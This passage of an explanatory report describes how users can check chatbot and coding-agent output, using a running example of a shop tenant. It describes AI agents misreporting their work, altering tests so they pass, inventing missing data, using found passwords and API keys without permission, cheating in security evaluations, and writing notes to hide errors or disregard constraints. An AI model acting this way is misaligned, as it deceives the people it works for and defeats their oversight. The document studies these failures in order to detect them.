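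Errors that models share would produce this pattern, because a second model would confirm the right answers and repeat many of the wrong ones. But the participants chose what to consult, so those who turned to another AI may have differed from the rest. The researchers also wrote most of the questions to confuse chatbots, which makes shared errors more likely than usual.

### Opening the cited source

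When an answer cites a source, the user can open the link, find the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and check that it applies to her case. The tenant would check that the housing code covers shops and is still in force. Some links do not lead to a source. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, describes this problem in the footnotes of a chatbot's polished answer about alternative cancer clinics.

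Many people never open the links a chatbot gives them. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, four of each person's eight answers came with links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Only 45 opened a link for all four answers. Participants weren't allowed to search the web themselves, so the links were their only way to check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where people could search freely, the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. At least some people seem willing to check an answer but prefer to find their own sources, which is sensible if they doubt the chatbot's choice of links.

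Opening a source seems to help somewhat. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links and didn't click. Since people chose whether to click, some of this difference may be because clickers were more careful in general. Clickers still got most of these questions wrong, even though the researchers had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate. Perhaps people skimmed the page, or opened one that didn't settle the question. Those who clicked also spent longer on each question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

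Searching the web independently has its own risks. Yazan and colleagues found no significant link between visiting non-AI pages and getting the answer right. They also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news made people more likely to believe it.

Checking the cited sources can reveal a false or unsupported claim, but it can't show what the answer left out, because the assistant doesn't cite a clause it never mentions. To find clause 31, the tenant has to search the lease for words such as "repair", "roof" and "at the tenant's expense", even if the summary doesn't use them. The search takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the assistant.

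### Asking whether the system is sure

The easiest check is to ask "Are you sure?" This sometimes works, because the model may go over the problem again and find a mistake. But the reply is also generated text, and a sycophantic model may respond to the user's doubt by backing down from a correct answer. One Reddit user complained that ChatGPT tells him he is correct whenever he objects, although he knows he often isn't. If a model gives in as readily when it is right as when it is wrong, the user can't use its retraction to judge whether the first answer was correct.

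A firm "yes" has the opposite problem, since it can reassure the user without giving her any new evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues saw signs of this in their smaller study. The 16 participants each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts. They could ask how confident it was or why its answer might be wrong, or tell it that it was wrong and to try again. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT repeated itself.

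Most of the answers were right the first time, which left little to correct, and all three changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Participants could also ask for sources or a simpler explanation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking about confidence. It used a June 2024 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may respond differently. Still, the result gives no reason to treat "yes, I'm sure" as evidence that an answer is correct.

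The tenant might do better to ask which of the ten statements in the summary is most likely to be wrong. Even a model that is overconfident about all of them may rank them sensibly, and she could use the ranking to decide which to check against the lease first. This only helps if she does check, and it won't reveal errors the model doesn't detect at all. Asking an agent whether it did the work it reports raises further problems.

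### How often people check

Reddit posts describe the habits of people who care enough about sycophancy to write about it. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, has broader data. Anthropic used one of its models to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%.

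People checked less when Claude had produced something such as a document or a piece of code. They checked facts in 5.5% of those conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and were also less likely to question the reasoning or point out missing context. Anthropic suggests that people may think work that looks finished doesn't need checking. But it also notes that they may test the work elsewhere, for example by running the code, and its data cover only what happens inside the chat. The tenant who reads her lease outside the chat would be counted as not checking. The true rate of checking is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

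Yazan and colleagues' browser records, which cover activity outside the chat, show far more checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 did so for none. These figures probably overstate ordinary checking, because each question came with a search button, participants earned a small bonus for right answers, and they knew the extension was recording them.

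Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did, and whether an answer was right made no detectable difference to whether they opened other pages. So people who always checked spent time on correct answers, while those who never checked had no protection from wrong ones. Participants were somewhat more likely to look at non-AI pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgment was unreliable. When the chatbot was right, people who thought the question was too hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer.

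People who trusted chatbots more also opened fewer outside pages. Trust may have made them careless, but checking may also have lowered trust. Participants rated their trust after the task, when some of those who checked may have just caught a chatbot making mistakes.

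## When an agent reports on its own work

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer has the whole answer in front of her, but an agent may take hundreds of steps and then summarize them in a few sentences. Those sentences mostly describe what the agent did, so the user can't check them by looking them up or asking a second model. Giving the same agent the task again doesn't help much either, because she can learn little about the first run from a second one.

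Honesty is in one respect easier to test in an agent than in a chatbot, whose answers a tester has to compare across many conversations. The software that runs an agent usually logs every command and its result, and the agent uses much of the same record to write its report. If the agent claims to have read a file it never opened, a tester can check the claim against the log without guessing at the agent's intentions. However, users rarely read the log.

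### One task from request to report

Suppose the tenant now sells online as well as in her shop. She has three years of sales in 36 monthly spreadsheets, with refunds typed inconsistently into a notes column. She asks a coding agent, which writes and changes software, to move the sales into her web shop's database, subtract the refunds, and add a page showing the sales tax due each quarter. She also asks it to run the program's tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the program gives the expected results. Fifty minutes later, she gets a five-line report.

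An agent makes a false completion report when it claims to have done, tested or found something that it did not. The table shows how each line of the agent's report to the user could mislead her, and what evidence would remain.

| Line in the report | What happened | Kind | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went through the notes in all 36 spreadsheets." | The agent read the notes in 20. | Work not done | The log shows no reading of the other 16, and their refunds are missing. |
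| "Sales are complete for every month." | The file for one March was damaged, so the agent entered the average of February and April. | Invented data | The March sales match no spreadsheet, and the log contains the command that wrote them. |
| "The import ran without problems." | The agent imported May twice, then deleted some real sales along with the duplicates. | Hidden mistake | The log contains the deletion, and the May total is too low. |
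| "The page uses the current tax rates." | The agent found her accountant's password in an old file and used it to look up the rates. | Undisclosed shortcut | The login appears in the log and in the accountant's records. |
| "All tests pass." | Two tests failed, so the agent changed the amounts they expected. | Tests made to pass | The test file has changed. |

If the agent had never run the tests, the log would contain no command to start them. The line about tax rates is true, but it leaves out what she would most want to know, much as the lease summary left out clause 31. The finished page would not show that the agent had logged in as her accountant.

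A false report can also be an honest mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that tried to repair a program whose database tables were missing. It added code to create them and told the user the tables would now exist. They didn't, because the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. The agent seems to have misunderstood its own code, though it should have sounded less sure, since it hadn't run the program.

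### False reports in ordinary work

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They checked 435 of the agents' work reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Of those 162, 100 contained more than one. The 37% includes honest mistakes and claims that merely went beyond the evidence, so it isn't a rate of dishonesty. The developers had chosen to make their logs public, so they may differ from other users.

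The researchers examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after doing a good deal of real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung at the next attempt.

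Of the 339 claims, 13 (4%) misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Skipped work is probably more common than that figure suggests, because the 339 include only claims that users had noticed, and users notice a plug-in that hangs much more easily than a file that was never read.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, also relied on what developers noticed. In 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 23% involved the agent reporting inaccurately on its own work. Such episodes became rarer overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Agents' programming may be improving faster than their descriptions of what they did. Where the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the agent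 corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%.

Conversations can also contain reports of work that no one was doing. In January 2026, OpenAI described an assistant that repeatedly promised to carry on working in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do either. (Users post incidents of this kind online too.)

### Reviews that skip files

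Researchers can find false reports that users wouldn't notice by setting the task themselves and logging what the agent does. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review, and nothing encouraged it to cheat. They then used the log to see which files had reached the model. They leniently counted a whole file as covered if the agent saw a single line found only in that file.

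Agents missed at least one file entirely in 68% of 1,140 runs across twelve models. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in only 20%. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Covered every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
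|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |

Grok made the fewest false claims of completeness, but mostly because it didn't mention the files it had missed. Leaving them out would not make a user any better informed, so a developer that counted only false statements could mistake a brief report for an honest one.

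The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was unfinished. Requiring the main agent to delegate work to helper agents increased the number of files covered. However, when the review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the final reports failed to disclose it, depending on the model.

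These rates describe long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to every job an agent does. The researchers made the file collections demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model or its developer at a disadvantage.

Developers' own figures can look much better. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card gives Claude Fable 5 a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% on coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests of this kind, Anthropic gives a model a ready-made coding log that contains failures a user would probably miss, and asks it to summarise the work. In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 missed something in 53 runs and claimed to have covered everything in 39 of them.

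Both results could be right. When a test fails, the log contains an error message that the model only has to mention. An unopened file leaves no error message, so the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. If this explains the difference, the tenant could conclude from a low rate in the system card that the agent will probably mention a failed test, but not that it read all 36 spreadsheets.

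System cards also acknowledge such problems without giving rates. Smyth and colleagues note the Claude Opus 5 card's warning that the model can pass on its helpers' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in coding work.

### Shortcuts in the British cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models in the study had to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task had rules about what the model could attack and how, and nobody had told the models to cheat. AISI counted a model as cheating if it pursued the flag by acting outside the task's scope or breaking its rules.

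A second language model monitored each run by reading the agent's actions and reasoning, and marked attempts to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had identified to estimate how many attempts it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank them.

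The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The most extreme attempt came in a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Even when a model described what it had done, it often said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. So if the tenant asks her agent whether it took any improper shortcuts, a "no" is weak evidence. She might do better to ask which accounts it logged in to, because that question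 doesn't depend on what the agent considers proper. (Developers have also tried training models to confess.)

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

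AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, and it doesn't use "cheating" to imply that a model intended to deceive. The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and don't measure how often models gave false reports. These tests also ask the model to break into systems. Importing a spreadsheet offers fewer opportunities to cheat, so rates this high shouldn't be expected there.

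The problem also appears outside security tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave GPT-5.6 Sol its standard software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

### OpenAI's six cases

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports under a new framework for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. Three of them show how an agent's account of its own work can mislead even a careful reader.

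Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a case in which a user asked a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model found someone's exposed API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service, and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. The answer would have looked like ordinary research, although it hid the unauthorized use of the key and the invented data.

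In another case, an unreleased model had to find lakes larger than five million square metres and cite a web source. It worked out the right answer with code but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that without telling the user. Anyone who opened the link would have found the answer confirmed, because the agent had written both the answer and the source. To notice the problem, the user would have had to check who published the page and when.

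The third concerns the notes that an agent writes for itself. During a long task, a model may summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the model's summaries included instructions to hide errors from users. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that some also included instructions to invent missing data and cover up mismatched versions of the source material. If the tenant's agent left such a note after making up the March sales, later steps might treat the figures as genuine. The closing report could then be false even though the final steps matched the notes.

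The remaining cases have less to do with reports to users. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its notes to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 affected notes. In the other two, agents used a software repository as a message board and shared files through a public website.

OpenAI said that these are individual instances and don't show how often its models behave this way. The company chose which cases to publish, and most arose while it was developing and testing models. The cases show that such behaviour is possible, but users can't compare OpenAI's agents with another company's on the basis of them.

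### Evidence worth more than the report

The tenant doesn't need to read the whole log to catch most of what went wrong with her sales. The cheapest useful check is to compare some of the results with the originals. She can choose five spreadsheets at random after the agent has finished and see whether their refunds appear in the database. If every month has refunds and the agent skipped 16 of the 36 files, the chance that at least one of her five is among the 16 is

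1 − (20/36 × 19/35 × 18/34 × 17/33 × 16/32) ≈ 96%.

That check takes a few minutes and no programming knowledge. But if the agent skipped only two files, it would have a 26% chance of finding one of them, and it would probably miss the single invented figure for March. For a figure that matters by itself, such as the total she will give the tax office, she has to check every month.

Rerunning the tests also takes little effort, since someone who knows the program can usually start them with one command, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent says. However, the tests that the agent altered would pass again, so she needs to run the versions from before it started. Tests can also miss problems they weren't written to check for. All 225 tests did pass for the agent that sent its work to the wrong place.

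The changed files show more, because programmers have tools that display each altered line beside the original. The new amounts in the test file would be easy to spot this way. The tenant can't read code, so she would have to pay someone to check the changes, and a large change can take hours to read. Even that person would find no sign that the agent had used the accountant's password if it hadn't saved anything.

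Only the log is likely to contain evidence of every fault in her report. It is long and technical, but she or a helper can search it for a spreadsheet's name, deletions, logins and the command that starts the tests. The log has to come from the software around the agent, because a list of actions written by the agent is still the agent's own account. Even a real log can be unreliable. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident clearly contained faked tool calls.

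A separate AI model can check an agent's report against its log for the user. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports and their logs and asked it to find claims that were false or unsupported. It caught 60% of them. With detailed instructions on what to compare, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. Their figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were bad, so in a set of 100, the instructed reviewer would catch about 17 of the 20 bad claims and wrongly flag about two good ones. The same team wrote the instructions and decided which claims were bad, so the reviewer may do less well elsewhere. The review also requires another run of an expensive model, and the user has to take time to check the flagged claims.

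Reviewers did much worse in an earlier study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), in which five language models judged whether customer-service agents in a simulation had completed their tasks. Their best AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even when they had the full task specification. They tended to judge a task complete when the agent's closing message was confident. The gap could be because those models were older, or because they judged the whole task instead of checking each claim against the log. A user who wants a second model's opinion should probably give it the log and ask about one claim at a time.

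Advani's results also suggest that agents are less likely to falsely claim success when someone else can see the outcome. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success 45% and 47% of the time, respectively. When they failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so only 3% of the time. Only the telecom tasks allowed this check, so something else about them could explain the difference.

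Skipping these checks can create extra work too. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a false or unsupported claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The mean time was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took much longer. These figures don't include the time the user spent reading or any harm done before she noticed the problem.

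Agents could make checking easier by attaching evidence to each claim. Yang and colleagues propose that the agent with the plug-in should have reported that the plug-in had passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, and that whether it would start in the real program still had to be checked. The tenant could ask her agent for a similar report listing the spreadsheets it had read and anything it had not tested. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions, and an agent that invents sales could also invent the list. But a specific claim about a named spreadsheet is much easier to check against the log than "Done".

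## Hidden changes of model and hidden commercial interests

Someone who has checked an assistant's work for months still assumes that the same model is answering and that nobody has paid to influence its advice. She can't confirm either from the answers. If the company has switched models, the answers she checked came from a system she no longer uses. If an insurer pays for recommendations, a tenant insuring her shop may buy the wrong policy even if everything the assistant tells her about it is true.

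### ChatGPT's silent switches

A router is a program that decides which of several models will answer a message. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with one in August 2025, and complaints soon followed. Fortune (2025) reported that one company founder thought the product felt broken whenever the routing failed. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which would explain answers with subtle contradictions, but he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing.

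In late September the complaints became more serious, because people who had chosen a particular model from ChatGPT's menu were getting answers from another. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au) gives a user's account of the discovery, but nobody has independently verified that account. On 27 September, someone posted technical data on X indicating that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said in a statement, reproduced by programmer Simon Willison (2025), that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

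OpenAI had described such routing in a blog post earlier that month, but only for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder points out that Turley's description covered far more conversations.

Some paying subscribers had accused OpenAI of secretly giving them inferior models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and one called the menu "UI theater". A subscriber who posted *There’s been no official announcement, no consent* on OpenAI's forum had selected GPT-4o but saw "GPT-5" under most of the answers, and concluded that the company was quietly phasing out GPT-4o. Turley's statement confirmed the switching but gave safety as the reason. Outsiders could detect that a different model had answered but had no way to verify the reason.

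A good argument for the router is that a person in crisis may well need a more careful model than the one she picked. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI left it to users to ask whether their model had been switched. A user who doesn't suspect a switch won't ask, and at the time she couldn't turn the router off either.

Asking an AI system which model it is is also a poor check in general. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several freely downloadable models about their identity, 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about their size or compression were right. When the researchers added a hidden instruction that began "You are LLaMA", models from other companies became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. So when ChatGPT names its model, the user is relying on OpenAI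 to have given it the right name.

### Claude's bad month

Users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining in early August 2025 that its answers had got worse. Some accused the company of weakening the model on purpose. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run Claude and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | What went wrong | Extent |
|---|---|---|
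| Misrouting, from 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| Compiler fault, from 25 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

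Users were right that something had changed. Anthropic denied that the change was deliberate and wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its report is detailed and unflattering, which makes it believable, but the denial still comes from the company itself. Users couldn't have told a fault from a cost-saving measure, because both would have given them worse answers.

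The complaints were hard to interpret because the faults affected people unevenly. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, her next ones were likely to go there too, so one programmer could have problems all afternoon while a colleague noticed none. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. In its first status notices, which Willison (2025) quoted at the time, Anthropic said the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, which was fair for most of August but not for the worst hour.

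Anthropic's own tests missed the decline. The company thinks this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss an earlier fault. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic says it will now run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and it asked people to keep sending complaints. Complaints had revealed the decline better than the benchmarks did, though it took most of August for anyone to act on them.

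### Testing whether the model has changed

A business that uses a model through an API, a connection between its own software and the provider's, can test the service without waiting for complaints. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for whether a service is running the model it advertises. The tester needs a trustworthy copy of that model for comparison. She can run the copy herself if anyone can download the model's files, as with Meta's Llama.

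Suppose a firm that sells lease summaries rents a Llama model from a cloud company and suspects that it is getting a cheaper model. The firm asks both the service and its own copy of Llama "Who pays for the roof?" several times with the same settings, then compares the two sets of answers. One answer from each would prove nothing, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

The firm's own copy of the model answers "tenant" four times. The service answers "tenant" once and "landlord" three times. The firm then counts how often pairs of answers match.

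| Pair | Number of pairs | Share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the firm's copy | 6 | 1.00 |
| Two answers from the service | 6 | 0.50 |
| One answer from each | 16 | 0.25 |

The distance between the two samples is the first share plus the second, minus twice the third:

*D* = 1.00 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.00.

If both sets came from the same model, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others and *D* would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. Real answers are longer than one word, so Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token (or character). They compare only answers to the same prompt.

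The firm still has to check whether a distance of 1.00 could be due to chance. It pools all eight answers, randomly assigns four to each side, and computes *D* again. There are 70 ways to assign them, and 10 of these give a distance of at least 1.00. If the two models were identical, the firm would see a gap this large 14% of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. With eight answers from each side in the same proportions, the figure falls to 0.7%. A real test has too many possible assignments to list, so the tester tries perhaps a thousand at random.

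Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The alterations included watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. The test's median detection rate was 77.4%. It did much worse with the mildest form of quantisation, which many people would consider harmless. When the researchers swapped in a different model, the test detected every swap except those between some closely related Llama models, which it detected only about three quarters of the time.

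They then tested 31 commercial Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any changes that could alter the output. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the team says it shared no results with any provider before publication.

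A failed test means the answers differ, not that they are worse or that somebody cheated. A provider may have compressed the model, made a mistake in the settings, or used software that rounds numbers differently. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' answers was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

### What the test misses

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. The easiest way is to send only some requests to the cheaper model. If that fraction is *q*, the distance shrinks to *q*² of what it would be if every request went there. At 20%, only 4% of the distance is left, and in their simulations with a compressed Llama model, the test then flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. The test would have had little chance of detecting Anthropic's routing fault in early August,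 when it affected 0.8% of requests.

A provider could also recognise testers' usual prompts and send those to the advertised model. Standard benchmarks are especially easy to recognise, and they wouldn't reliably detect compression. One Llama model scored 78.17% on a widely used knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% when compressed.

If a provider reveals the probabilities the model gave to its words, a tester can compare them with those from her own copy of the model. They are more sensitive to small changes than the text is, but they also vary somewhat with hardware and software, and many providers don't reveal them. The most robust option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program and model are running. In one benchmark under heavy load, it reduced output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and a cheating provider has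 no reason to.

None of this helps the tenant much, because she can't download ChatGPT or Claude to use as a reference copy. A patient user of a closed model could save a few hundred answers to fixed questions, then ask the questions again later and compare the new answers with the old ones. This could show that the service had changed, which the users who complained about ChatGPT and Claude couldn't show, but not why it had changed.

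### Resellers

The strongest recent evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three closely. It used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 model connections it tested, 11 failed and another three differed noticeably from the official versions.

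Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. A user with a medical question would have had no reason to suspect this, because the product name was the same. A mismatch doesn't establish what the seller intended, and the results don't extend to the 14 services the researchers didn't test. People who buy a discounted model from an anonymous seller also take a bigger risk than people who use ChatGPT directly.

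A reseller may substitute another model for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap way to test resellers and estimate what share of requests they send to another model.

### Charging for tokens nobody can count

Substitution gives the customer less than she paid for. A provider that charges by the token can also serve exactly the right model and overstate how much it produced, as when it bills "Damascus" as four tokens instead of two. Artola Velasco and colleagues show why this tempts the provider. Leaving out the cost of the deception itself, its profit on an answer is

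profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost of generating the answer.

The provider's cost depends on the tokens the model really generated, and the customer cares only about the text. Reporting an extra token changes neither, so its whole price is profit. Competition can make this worse, because a provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn as much from each answer as its rival and win the customers who compare advertised prices.

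One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability of each token. A customer could then object if a provider billed "Damascus" as four tokens that the model would almost never have produced. The researchers prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. They wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. With a small Llama model set to produce varied text, the program overcharged by up to 11.2% when the plausibility rule was loose and up to 0.28% when it was strict.

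Charging by the character would remove the incentive, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the model splits it into tokens. The provider's margin would then vary between answers, but it could set the price to keep the same average. This works for text that the customer can see. But many providers also charge for reasoning that they don't display in full, and the customer can't count the hidden characters or tokens.

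People who pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing, don't face this problem. But a flat fee gives the company a reason to spend less on each answer, and the simplest way to do that is to use a cheaper model.

### Product advice with a sponsor

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant which insurance she should get for the shop. It says one company's policy suits her best and correctly adds that the policy covers water damage and theft. If that insurer had not paid, the same model would have recommended a rival's policy on the same facts. Its claim that this policy suits her best conflicts with the recommendation it would have made without the payment, so the advice is dishonest even though each detail about the policy is accurate.

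*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when a chatbot steers their choices. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers told the assistant to steer them subtly, without lying, towards one product, and varied which one. Afterwards, 61% of participants said they had noticed an attempt to influence them and 39% said they hadn't. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was weaker, but still present, among those who said they had noticed.

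The title overstates the result a little, since most participants detected the steering. But a choice between two products makes it fairly easy to see which one the assistant is promoting, and the survey question may have made some people suspicious.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic test. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a real book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

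| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

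The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the zeros. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

The chatbot's words made the difference, since putting sponsored books first in a chat had little more effect than putting them near the top of a search page. The chatbot that hid its intention sold fewer sponsored books than the pushy one but still far more than the search page, and hardly anyone noticed its intention. The results didn't differ significantly between the five models.

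Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. These results may understate the harm that real sponsorship could do, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A real seller might pay to promote whatever has the highest margin or is hardest to sell. A disappointing novel is also a much smaller loss than an insurance policy that excludes the roof, and the tenant might not discover the exclusion for years.

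### Labels on advertising

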